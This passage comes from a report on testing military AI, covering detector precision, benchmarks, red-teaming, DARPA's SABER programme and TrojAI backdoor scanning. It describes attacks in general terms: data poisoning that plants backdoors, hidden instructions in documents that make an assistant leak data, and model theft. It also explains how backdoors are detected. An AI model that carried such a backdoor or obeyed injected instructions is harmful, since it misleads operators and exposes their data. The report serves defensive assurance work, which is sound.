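If 100 of 20,000 vehicles are armoured and the rest are civilian, a detector that exactly meets its limits marks 90 armoured vehicles and 199 civilian ones. About 31% of its 289 marks are therefore correct. Tests with crews are needed to measure how well operators catch the 199 mistaken marks.

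Even if the detector found all 100 armoured vehicles, the proportion of correct marks would rise only to 33%. For nine marks in ten to be correct with recall still at 90%, the false-mark rate would have to be about 0.05%. Demonstrating that rate by the zero-failure rule would require nearly 6,000 independent civilian vehicles. A programme that works out this number early may decide to restrict the detector to areas near the front, where armoured vehicles are common, instead of paying for such a test.

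The mix of vehicles in the test set can hide this problem. Testers often include equal numbers of armoured and civilian vehicles, because armoured ones are scarce and the team wants as many as it can get. On such a set, the same detector makes 90 correct marks for every wrong one, so its precision is 99%. In the rear area, the chance that a mark is correct is only about a third of that. Precision depends on the mix, so testers should recalculate it for the mix that crews expect. They can use the recall and false-mark rate from the test set, provided that the vehicles themselves are similar.

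### Degrading the inputs, and a case of changed conditions

Testers can find out how close the detector is to failure by deliberately damaging its inputs. They start with images on which it does well and add one kind of damage in steps, such as blur, haze or the compression that a weak radio link imposes. Suppose recall falls from 93% to 92%, then to 90%, and then to 61% at the fourth level of compression. The team now knows which level causes the sharp drop and can check how often the real link compresses video that heavily. Because the same vehicles appear at every step, the comparison is also more precise than one between separate sets of flights.

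JATIC includes a tool for this, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which generates realistic image damage. Kitware's *JATIC Interoperability* describes how testers can run it through MAITE, a library that gives different models and tools a standard interface, so that a second laboratory can repeat the test on another contractor's detector. The toolkit simulates damage caused by weather and equipment, not the worst damage an enemy could devise.

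Artificial haze may lack some feature of real haze that matters to the model, so testers should confirm the result with a few flights in real haze. Image processing also cannot reproduce some changes. For example, it cannot turn a photograph taken from the side into an accurate view from above, because the original does not show the roof.

A change of that kind made an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program perform poorly. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The Air Force first had the program search for one surface-to-surface missile in images taken at an angle by one sensor. It then had the program search for several missiles in images taken from almost directly overhead by another sensor. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe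 about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence in its results was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) carried the story on 13 December 2021, which confirms the date but adds no independent evidence. A 2026 retelling in Military Times says the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described a narrower test in which the sensor and the viewing angle had changed. His figures were spoken and approximate, and Defense One gives neither the number of images nor a definition of accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the case can't show which of them caused the drop in accuracy. It is good evidence, though, that a model's reported confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls sharply.

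Testers can check for this by grouping the detector's boxes by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. The scores are well calibrated if the share of correct boxes matches the stated confidence, as when 180 of 200 boxes with a confidence near 90% are right in daylight. If only 50 of 200 boxes with the same stated confidence are right over snow, an operator who trusts the score will be misled. Good calibration inside the envelope doesn't show that the scores are reliable outside it, so testers also need some data from beyond the boundary.

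Older figures for Maven suggest that ordinary bad weather can have a similar effect on accuracy. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven was roughly 60% accurate overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in conditions such as poor visibility. The software may have changed since then, and a fair comparison would also need the analysts' accuracy in the same weather.

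### Benchmarks for language models

Testers usually evaluate a language-model assistant with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Public benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning. A high score in graduate-level physics is weak evidence that the assistant can summarise 30 patrol reports without omitting the only mention of a mined bridge.

A mission-specific benchmark is built around the task the model will perform. For the patrol reports, a team might collect 200 sets of old reports, prepare a checklist of required facts for each, and have officers write summaries under normal time pressure. The officers' results provide the baseline needed to judge whether a score of 83% is good.

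A benchmark score can be meaningless if the benchmark's questions and answers are in the model's training data, because the model may simply reproduce them. This problem, called contamination, arises because developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. To avoid it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, keeps test data away from developers in AITE, a programme it launched in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes one test in which models must recognise public safety events in imagery over 3,000 trials. Military testers face a harder version of the problem, because sending a secret question to a model on the developer's own computers would disclose it.

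Evaluators also have to decide what a score refers to. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces statistical guidance from February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. A staff officer cares about generalised accuracy, because new reports won't be in the benchmark. Estimates of it are also less certain, because they depend on which questions happened to be chosen. When NIST compared 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

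Assistants that sample their wording can also answer the same question differently each time, so testers should ask it more than once. If the team asks 200 questions five times each and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.8, the calculation used for flights and frames shows that the 1,000 answers provide only as much evidence about new questions as about 238 independent ones. Repetition is still useful because it measures consistency. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full text of the guidance, splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question.

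NIST found that models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks but failed in different ways. On word problems about simple tables, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On logical fallacies, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Headquarters staff can learn to avoid a type of question that an assistant always gets wrong, but erratic errors are harder to anticipate, and one correct answer in a demonstration is weak evidence that the assistant will get the same question right again.

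In January 2026, NIST also published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes automated benchmarks as useful when time and expertise are short but unable to meet every evaluation objective.

DoD has tried to buy a common system for this work. On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an "evaluation harness" and government-specific benchmarks under an effort named Mystic Depot. The harness is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, scores the results and reports them. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), it must run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection, which would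 let testers keep test questions secret. It must also simulate degraded networks and support automated red-teaming.

Vendors also had to propose a method for building benchmarks, from identifying the capabilities a mission needs to breaking them into measurable tasks. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the benchmarks should also resist gaming and use openly available models to set fair baselines. Michael Peck, a Defense News correspondent, reports that the harness should give no vendor a systematic advantage and should let experts compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. That comparison matters because an assistant that scores well may still slow down the officer who has to check its work.

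Proposals were due on 24 March. Neither office appears to have publicly announced an award by early December 2026, so Mystic Depot is evidence of what the government thinks it lacks, but not yet of a working capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that DoD has no standardised and enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. A harness would address the lack of standardisation, but to make a score enforceable, DoD itself would have to write a rule barring models that fall below it from entering service.

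## Red-teaming military AI

Tools such as JATIC's can show how the detector copes with haze or a weak radio link, which can occur without enemy action. An enemy will search for whatever harms the detector most, so a red team has to search for it first. Red-teaming means making authorised attempts to cause a system to fail, in the way an adversary or a careless user might. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, and testers still call the defenders the blue team.

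Unlike a recall test, which produces a rate, a red team produces examples of failure and a record of what it took to cause each one. The examples are useful because of this record, most of which depends on decisions the team makes before its first attack.

### Choosing an enemy and getting permission

The team begins with a threat model, which describes the goals, knowledge, access and budget of the adversary it will play. One adversary for the detector is an armoured company that needs to cross open ground unnoticed. It has paint, netting and perhaps some printed panels, but nobody in it has seen the software. Another is a foreign intelligence service, which might have a year, a large budget and a way into the contractor's data store. Even if the red team defeats the detector with the intelligence service's resources, an ordinary armoured company may still be unable to hide from it. The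 team therefore needs to record which adversary it played for each result.

The team also needs written authority before testing begins. The document should list the systems the team may attack, the dates, the data it may see and the person who can stop the test. Jamming can disturb aircraft outside the range, and an attack over a network can spread further than planned (tests of AI agents have reached real networks). Scope also affects what a result means. If a team steals an operator's password and switches off the detector, it has found a serious fault but learned nothing about the model.

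DoD has long experience of authorising cyber red teams but much less of authorising AI red teams. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) research programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). In a briefing of the same name, Bastian (2025) reported that no DoD organisation had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams, and that the department had no testing ground for them.

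### How much the team may know

A red team with access to the model's parameters can calculate which small changes to an image would most disrupt the model's output, while a team without that access has to guess or practise on a substitute model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access that the programme will compare. In general use, they mean roughly the following.

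| Access | What the team has | What a successful attack on the detector shows |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's parameters and code | The flaw exists, though an enemy might have to steal the model to find it |
| Grey-box | Partial knowledge, such as the type of model | An enemy with a leaked document might manage it |
| Black-box | Only the model's outputs for inputs the team chooses | An enemy who captures a working ground station might manage it |
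| Hidden-box | Neither the model nor its outputs | An enemy might manage it with no inside help |

White-box testing finds more flaws per week because the team skips the months an enemy would spend gaining access, but for the same reason it overstates the immediate danger. Teams can sensibly search with full access first, then retry the worst attacks with less. If those attacks fail at the hidden-box level, the reassurance is only temporary, since an enemy who later steals the model will have full access (the first row of the table).

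### Where an attack can enter

Bastian thinks researchers have been wrong to concentrate on the model itself. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that an attacker could also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the links between them. His briefing marks eight weak points along the path from the battlefield, through stored data and training, to the model in use.

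The best-known attacks place decoys in the scene or alter objects with the camouflage and stuck-on patterns described earlier. A system might classify a bus full of passengers as a tank if the bus has the right pattern on its side. These attacks are less reliable outdoors than in a laboratory because the pattern has to work despite glare, rain, distance and an awkward viewing angle, and the enemy cannot choose when the drone will pass.

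Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. It is especially hard to catch in testing because the damage can be selective. DARPA gave bidders the example of a vehicle whose poisoned model drives badly in one kind of environment but still does well on test ranges. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. Language models are vulnerable because developers train them on public text. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Popular chatbots have cited sites linked to the network, and DoD staff use commercial models through GenAI.mil.

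Model theft does harm only by enabling other attacks. An attacker can copy the parameters from a captured device, or reconstruct part of the model by studying its outputs, and then prepare those attacks without time pressure. Cyber and electronic attacks can change the model's inputs, for instance by altering stored data or disturbing a sensor. DARPA distinguishes the route of an attack from its effect, so it counts a network intrusion that makes a vision model misread the road as an attack on AI. It calls a sequence of such steps an AI kill chain.

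Language-model assistants process instructions and documents as the same kind of text, so an adversary can hide instructions in a document that the assistant will later summarise. According to ExecutiveGov, researchers used this method to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. An intelligence assistant that summarises captured or intercepted papers is exposed to this attack because it routinely processes text written by the enemy.

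### Scoring the damage and checking the repair

An attack that fools a model matters only to the extent that it changes the mission's outcome. In a hypothetical field exercise, crews using a vehicle detector give a timely warning in 46 of 50 runs. In another 50 runs, printed panels cut the detector's recall from 92% to 60%, but crews still warn in time in 44 because they also watch the video. A second attack lowers recall only to 89%, but it always hides the leading vehicles, and timely warnings drop to 31. The second attack is therefore more urgent to fix, even though the panels reduce recall much more.

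Reports on language models often give an attack success rate, the share of hostile inputs that produced a bad response. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that a rate measured in one session may not repeat in another. The rate also depends on the inputs. A rate of 2% for one assistant and 10% for another may mean only that the second assistant's testers asked harder questions, or questions closer to its real work.

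Attacks on military AI can have effects beyond a single mission. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by Britain's foreign ministry, examines how they could affect escalation, trust and attribution. A commander who can't tell whether a system malfunctioned or was attacked may respond to the wrong cause, a risk that counting timely warnings doesn't measure.

Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding after scoring, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has caused no new problems. They consider red-teaming without these steps to be just for show.

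A detector retrained on every panel that fooled it may simply memorise them, so a careful red team withholds some for retesting. Suppose the team makes 50 such panels, gives the developer 30 to add to the training data, and keeps 20. If the retrained detector resists 28 of the 30 but only 9 of the 20, the weakness is still there. The tester must also repeat the ordinary recall and false-mark tests, since retraining can improve performance on disguised vehicles but worsen it on plain ones.

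### From GARD to SABER

DARPA's earlier programme in this field, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), worked mainly on defences. Its researchers came from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. NDTV's *Pentagon Working On Technology To Prevent AI Killing Machines From Turning Rogue* lists what they released to other researchers:

- Armory, a virtual testbed for repeatable comparisons of defences
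- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for defending and evaluating models
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches work on object detectors in the real world
- a collection of "test dummies", each representing a common approach to defence

GARD also passed some of its tools to CDAO. The tools made it easier for laboratories to repeat one another's work, but did not show how much of that work would carry over to a battlefield. In 2025, Bastian listed the shortage of adequate tools for operational red-teaming on a slide illustrated partly with material from the documentation of GARD's toolbox.

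DARPA created SABER to fill that gap. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation for bids, observes that most published attacks assumed perfect control of the model's input and unrestricted access to its parameters. Such results set an upper limit on the danger, but nobody knew how close to it a real attacker could come. Military AI might be easier to defeat than its buyers assume, or many well-known attacks might fail in ordinary conditions such as light rain.

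The programme divides the work among three groups. Contractors build attack tools, and one of them combines the tools into a single kit. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Blue teams supply systems they have already developed, which should be close to deployment.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
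| Expected sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) | Optical, perhaps thermal |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In three dimensions, from any direction |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Make more reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Site in the bidders' budgets | Seattle | West Point, New York |

The differences affect how hard each system is to attack. A red team can guess where a ground vehicle will pass and place something beside the track, but the vehicle may check its camera against lidar and radar. The drone has fewer sensors to deceive, but the red team cannot be sure of its viewing angle. DARPA told bidders to consider effects on several sensors at once. It also barred the red team from taking over a vehicle's steering directly, because that would bypass the AI.

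According to the solicitation, the red team would start with no passwords, no parameters and no planted backdoors. In later answers to bidders, DARPA added that it would provide different amounts of information to compare the four levels of access. This comparison may be the most useful part of SABER for other programmes, because it could show how much more effective stolen parameters make an attack on a moving vehicle, and therefore whether protecting the model file deserves money that might otherwise go on retraining.

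Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments of about a week, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment the team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. DARPA then scores the red team with a formula called the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (w1 × P + w2 × T + w3 × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the three weights add to 1. Attacks that do more damage, take less time or cost less score higher. DARPA wants the score to exceed the baseline by 10%, 20% and 40% in the three later experiments.

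The score rises when an attack takes less time or costs less, as well as when it does more damage. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from its normal average of 20 km/h to 10, so P is 0.5. With time (T) at 0.4, cost (C) at 0.3 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the sum in brackets is 0.425 and the score is 2.35. If the team then cuts time and cost by 70% each, the score rises to 3.31, which beats the 40% target although the attack slows the vehicle no further. Cheaper attacks do increase risk, because more enemies can afford them, but an official deciding whether to field a system needs to see the three components separately. DARPA may also change the weights between exercises, in which case the vehicle's score and the drone's won't be comparable.

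SABER's hypothesis is that a team with the new tools assesses systems more effectively than one without them. The design tests this only loosely, because the same red team returns to the same vehicle four times in nine months and would probably improve through familiarity even with its old tools. A second team that saw the vehicle for the first time in month nine would help separate the effect of the tools from that of familiarity.

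DARPA had hoped to start SABER in November 2025 and made its first known awards in February 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces the notice of BAE Systems' contract, worth $3,888,370. DARPA agreed to reimburse the company's costs instead of fixing a price, saying there was limited or no historical data for estimating the effort. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes the work as a mix of physical, cyber, electronic and AI-specific techniques. Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075 and runs from February 2026 to January 2028. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in a commercial procurement database, lists 51 bids for it. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract for $4 million; the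 company leads the development of physical-world attacks. Together the three awards are worth up to about $12.6 million.

If DARPA has followed the solicitation's timetable from 1 February, the first exercise began in June 2026, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. No results appear to be public as of early December. Any results may remain unpublished, because participants in the exercises need Secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. The public record on SABER describes what DoD could not do in March 2025 and how it planned to learn to do it, but contains no evidence yet about how easily an enemy could defeat a fielded system.

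Meanwhile, autonomous vehicles are moving towards service. In mid-October 2026, DARPA sent four ground vehicles from its off-road driving programme, RACER, to search for a simulated enemy at Fort Knox. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the vehicles moved and detected targets without help, and that a person approved the simulated engagement. The testers considered the vehicles ready to deploy. The article mentions no attempt to deceive their sensors. One company that asked about SABER assumed that the ground system under attack would be a RACER vehicle, and DARPA's reply neither confirmed nor corrected this.

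SABER also leaves out generative AI entirely. It covers models that interpret data, such as the detector, and not assistants that write text.

### The crowdsourced pilot in military medicine

CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program, run with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, invited potential users of language models to look for faults in them. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models in two prospective uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. DoD announced the results on 2 January 2025.

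CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) repeated the figure but dropped the word "potential" from the headline and the text. Neither article defines a finding, so the total could include both an invented drug allergy in a summary and a brusque tone. If 30 participants noticed the same omission, it might count once or 30 times.

Both articles also omit the severity of the faults, which matters more than the total. Ten errors that could kill a patient would be a stronger reason to reject a model than 800 awkward phrasings. Neither article gives the number of attempts. Eight hundred faults would average one in every five conversations if there were 4,000 conversations, but one in every hundred if there were 80,000. A fair comparison of the three models would need a fault count for each, obtained with equal testing effort.

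Both articles appeared within days of the announcement and could report only what DoD intended to do next. It expected to build benchmark datasets from the findings, use them to evaluate later products and draw on them for policy. These uses are sensible, but they are different from repairing a model and retesting it, and neither article describes any repair. The pilot therefore shows that clinicians can quickly produce a large supply of test material, but not how safe any of the three models was. DoD itself called the work early piloting and experimentation.

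### Expert, crowdsourced and automated teams

The three kinds of team are likely to notice different things. The table gives only tendencies, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of all three on the same military system.

| Team | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Attacks that combine several weaknesses, including physical ones | Errors that only someone in the user's job would recognise |
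| Crowd of users | Plausible but wrong answers in realistic work | Attacks that need special skill, equipment or access |
| Automated tools | Many variations on known attacks, and old flaws that return after an update | New kinds of attack, and errors that the scoring software can't recognise |

The expertise needed to red-team military AI is split between two groups. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for government-led red-teaming of AI companies, notes that cyber red teams are good at breaking into infrastructure but usually lack experience attacking machine learning systems. Machine learning specialists often lack the tradecraft of a hostile state. In the case of the detector, a cyber team might reach the training data without knowing which images to change, while machine learning specialists might know which images to change but be unable to reach them. SABER addresses this by hiring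 both kinds of specialist and requiring them to share everything.

Another gap is that most testing of language models takes place in English, as Majumdar and colleagues note. A red team testing an assistant that reads intercepted Russian messages needs to be able to write such messages.

Expert teams are also slow compared with DoD's timetable for adopting language models. Its AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable on the market, within 30 days of release, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. One SABER exercise takes nine times as long. Automation is the obvious response, and DoD asked for automated red-teaming as part of Mystic Depot. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a product from the company Dreadnode in which an operator states an aim in ordinary language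 and an AI agent selects the attacks, runs them and collects the results. According to the paper's subtitle, this cuts the time needed "from weeks to hours". Dreadnode has an interest in that claim, and running attacks faster does not guarantee finding the important flaws.

Judging the results then becomes the bottleneck. Suppose an automated team collects 50,000 responses from an assistant, of which 100 are harmful. A second model reads them all, catches 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Only about 8% of its 1,088 flags are correct because harmful responses are rare, just as most of the detector's marks are wrong when armoured vehicles are rare. People still have to read the flagged responses, which is consistent with the lessons Srivastava and colleagues cite from red-teaming 100 generative AI products, where automation widened coverage but human oversight remained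 indispensable.

A programme with a limited budget could first use automated tools to test each new version against known attacks, then have users try the assistant on real work, and finally have experts spend their few weeks on attacks that the tools and users would not find.

### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Testers can treat flaws in the same way. Two teams examine the same version of the detector without sharing notes. Team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. So B found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B finds 30% of flaws in general, then its own 30 flaws are 30% of the total:

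estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 that nobody has found.

The estimate is rough even under good conditions. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 97, with a range of about 65 to 129 from chance alone. The teams also have to agree on what makes two flaws the same. A stricter definition that reduces the overlap from 12 to 10 raises the estimate to 120, while a looser one that increases the overlap to 15 lowers it to 80.

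A deeper problem is that the formula assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, some are obvious to any competent team and others are obscure. The obvious ones appear on both lists and increase the overlap, which makes the two searches look more thorough than they were. In the following case, twice as many flaws produce the same lists.

| | Flaws that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find, on average |
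|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Hard | 180 | 24 | 18 | 2.4 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The testers would again calculate a total of 100 flaws from the lists alone and believe that 42 remained. In fact, 142 would remain, nearly all of them hard to find.

Simple algebra gives the size of the error. Let a be the chance that team A finds a given flaw and b the chance that team B does. Across N flaws, the expected overlap is N × (average a × average b + covariance). The covariance, which the formula omits, is positive if the same flaws tend to be easy for both teams. In the table, the averages are 0.20 and 0.15, so their product is 0.03, but both teams find 12 of the 200 flaws, or 0.06. The overlap is twice what equal difficulty would produce, so the estimate is half the true total.

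The formula can also overestimate the number of flaws when the teams specialise. If team A works only with paint and team B only through the network, they might find just three flaws in common, and the formula would give 400. For most pairs of similar teams, the estimate is better read as a minimum. It does not include flaws that neither team could find.

The method also requires independent teams. Two contractors who run the same automated toolkit will produce similar lists, which will make the estimated number of undiscovered faults too low. SABER pools its contractors' work in one red team, which suits the development of tools but rules out this calculation. The medical pilot could have supported a similar calculation, provided the organisers recorded which participants reported each fault.

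### What a failed attack is worth

A common objection to red-teaming is that it can reveal flaws but can never show that none are left. The objection is correct for any unlimited claim, because no series of failed attacks proves that nobody will ever fool the detector. The zero-failure arithmetic that worked for civilian vehicles can't prove this either, because an enemy won't choose a paint scheme at random.

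A red team's failure to find a serious flaw is evidence that the system has none, and this evidence is stronger when the team is better at finding flaws. Suppose officials put the chance of a serious flaw at 30% before the test, and the red team finds such a flaw 80% of the time when there is one. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8%. If the team finds such flaws only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 26%.

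A programme can measure that skill by planting known flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the team finds. Finding eight out of ten would support the figure of 80%, but the test would probably overstate the team's skill somewhat, because it can only include kinds of flaws that somebody has already thought of.

A successful attack can refute a claim in an assurance case outright, but a failed attack supports a claim only if the claim is narrow enough to match what the team tried. "The detector resists camouflage" is too broad. A better claim is that a team of four with two weeks, $50,000 and no access to the model could not reduce timely warnings below 80%. The evidence should include the threat model, the software version, the hours spent and the attacks that failed, so that a later reader can judge how hard the team tried. The claim should lapse when any of these conditions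 changes, for example if the enemy captures a ground station.

Unlike ordinary tests, red-teaming can also show the time, skill and resources an attack requires, whether the crew notices that something is wrong, and whether earlier fixes still work. An official may accept a flaw that a hostile state would need six months to exploit, but reject one that a conscript could exploit in an afternoon with paint.

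Red teams cannot yet test some claims. A red team can try to poison the data that a contractor uses to retrain a detector, and SABER plans tests of this kind. It cannot test the huge collections of public text behind a commercial language model in the same way, because the text may have been corrupted before the military chose the model. *AI Integrity* recommends red-teaming for most threats to a model's integrity but acknowledges that it is unclear how to red-team this one.

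## Looking inside the model

A backdoor may respond to one paint scheme or one phrase out of millions, so a red team can work for months without setting it off. With interpretability methods, an analyst can also examine the model's parameters, or the features that drive its outputs, for signs of behaviour that has not yet appeared in tests. Engineers use related methods to find ordinary faults during development and to explain outputs to operators.

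The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI, a programme on screening models for backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the methods and results in detail. DARPA had earlier funded a programme on explaining models to users.

| Use | Question about the detector | Access needed | US government role |
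|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Does it recognise tanks, or the mud they stand on? | Images with known answers, usually the parameters, and ideally the training data | IARPA funded research on flaws in clean models |
| Screening a supplied model | Did someone plant a backdoor before delivery? | The parameters, and often a few clean images or a collection of comparable models | IARPA funded research and trial scans |
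| Explaining an output | Why did it draw this box? | The outputs at least, and the parameters for many methods | DARPA funded research and user studies |

Paying for research is much weaker evidence of adoption than using its results to accept or reject a system. To rely on a backdoor scanner, a defence organisation would need a threshold for rejecting a model, a plan for handling false alarms and a contract that gave it the model's parameters.

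### Finding faults with heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image according to how strongly it influenced the model's output. One common method uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes when a pixel changes slightly. The software multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient and displays the results as colours. Calculating gradients requires access to the model's parameters. An analyst without that access can cover one part of the image at a time and record how far the score falls, but this takes longer.

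Suppose the heat map for a correct box is brightest on the mud under the tank's tracks. The detector may have learned to recognise mud, but the map alone doesn't prove it. The team can check by filming both tanks on tarmac and muddy fields with no tanks. If recall drops on tarmac and boxes appear over empty mud, the detector is relying on mud, and the developer knows which images to add to the training data.

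Heat maps also depend on choices that their viewers rarely see. A refinement called integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline, often a completely black picture, and adds up the gradients along the path from one to the other:

influence of a pixel = (pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient along the path

Reese and colleagues point out that changing the baseline can change the result. With a black baseline, any black pixel has an influence of zero, because the first bracket is zero. If a detector relied on the dark shadow beneath a hull, the map would therefore highlight nothing there. With a grey baseline, the shadow could be highlighted, even though the model and its decision were the same.

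Shortcuts such as the mud can be a security problem as well as a fault. Reese and colleagues call them natural Trojans and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An enemy who discovered such an association could use it like a planted trigger, even though nobody planted it. In an exploratory analysis, the TrojAI test teams compared a clean model's errors on images of military facilities by time, place and cloud cover. Errors on pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from errors on pictures from other times by far more than chance would explain (a z-score of −14.3). The comparison used the model's predictions and facts about each picture, so it could not show why the hour mattered. Shadows might be responsible, or the pictures from that hour might come from a few distinctive sites.

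### How TrojAI tested backdoor scanners

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started work in 2020 and in 2022 added research on removing backdoors. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and cannot inspect the training data. A defence ministry buying the armoured-vehicle detector could easily be in that position.

NIST led the testing. Over the programme, the test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned, and divided them into rounds by task. The smallest had only a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In a typical detection round, the work went as follows:

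1. The testers trained clean and poisoned models for one task, such as finding objects in street scenes.
2. They released some of the models with labels showing which were poisoned, so that the research teams could develop scanners.
3. Each team sent its scanner to NIST as a sealed software package.
4. NIST ran the package on hidden models, on machines cut off from the internet, and published the scores.
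5. The testers kept a further set of models to check whether teams had tuned their scanners to the hidden ones through repeated submissions.

This design prevented researchers from studying a hidden model by hand, so that the test measured the scanner's performance and not the researcher's skill. The testers also made later rounds harder by releasing fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned.

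The main score was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means perfect separation. NIST had first used a score that also penalised badly calibrated probabilities, but the teams spent much of their time adjusting those probabilities, so the programme switched to AUC. A scanner with an AUC of 0.93 ranks models well, but its stated probabilities may still be badly calibrated, and a buyer can't tell from the AUC alone what its false-alarm rate would be at a given threshold.

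### Detecting a backdoor from the weights

Most of a model's parameters are weights, the numbers it multiplies signals by as they pass between layers. Planting a backdoor changes some of these weights. In weight analysis, evaluators look for traces of that change without running the model on any image or text.

In the most common version, an analyst starts with many models known to be clean or poisoned. For each layer of each model, software calculates summary figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. The analyst uses these figures to train a second program, called a classifier, to recognize combinations that tend to accompany backdoors. Given the same figures for a suspect model, the classifier returns the probability that it contains a backdoor.

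A team at the University of California, San Diego, used a simpler sign that applies when a trigger makes the model assign any input to one chosen class. That class has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, so its weights in the last layer tend to add up to an unusually large total. Suppose a model sorts vehicles into five classes, and the totals are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.8. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which gives 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90. With five values, a result above about 0.71 is unlikely to be chance, so the fifth class deserves investigation. The test would not work on a model with only two classes, armoured and civilian, because two totals are too few to reveal an outlier.

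Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, took a more direct approach and used the weights themselves as evidence. Their method, linear weight classification, has five steps:

1. Collect clean and poisoned models with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and size of layers.
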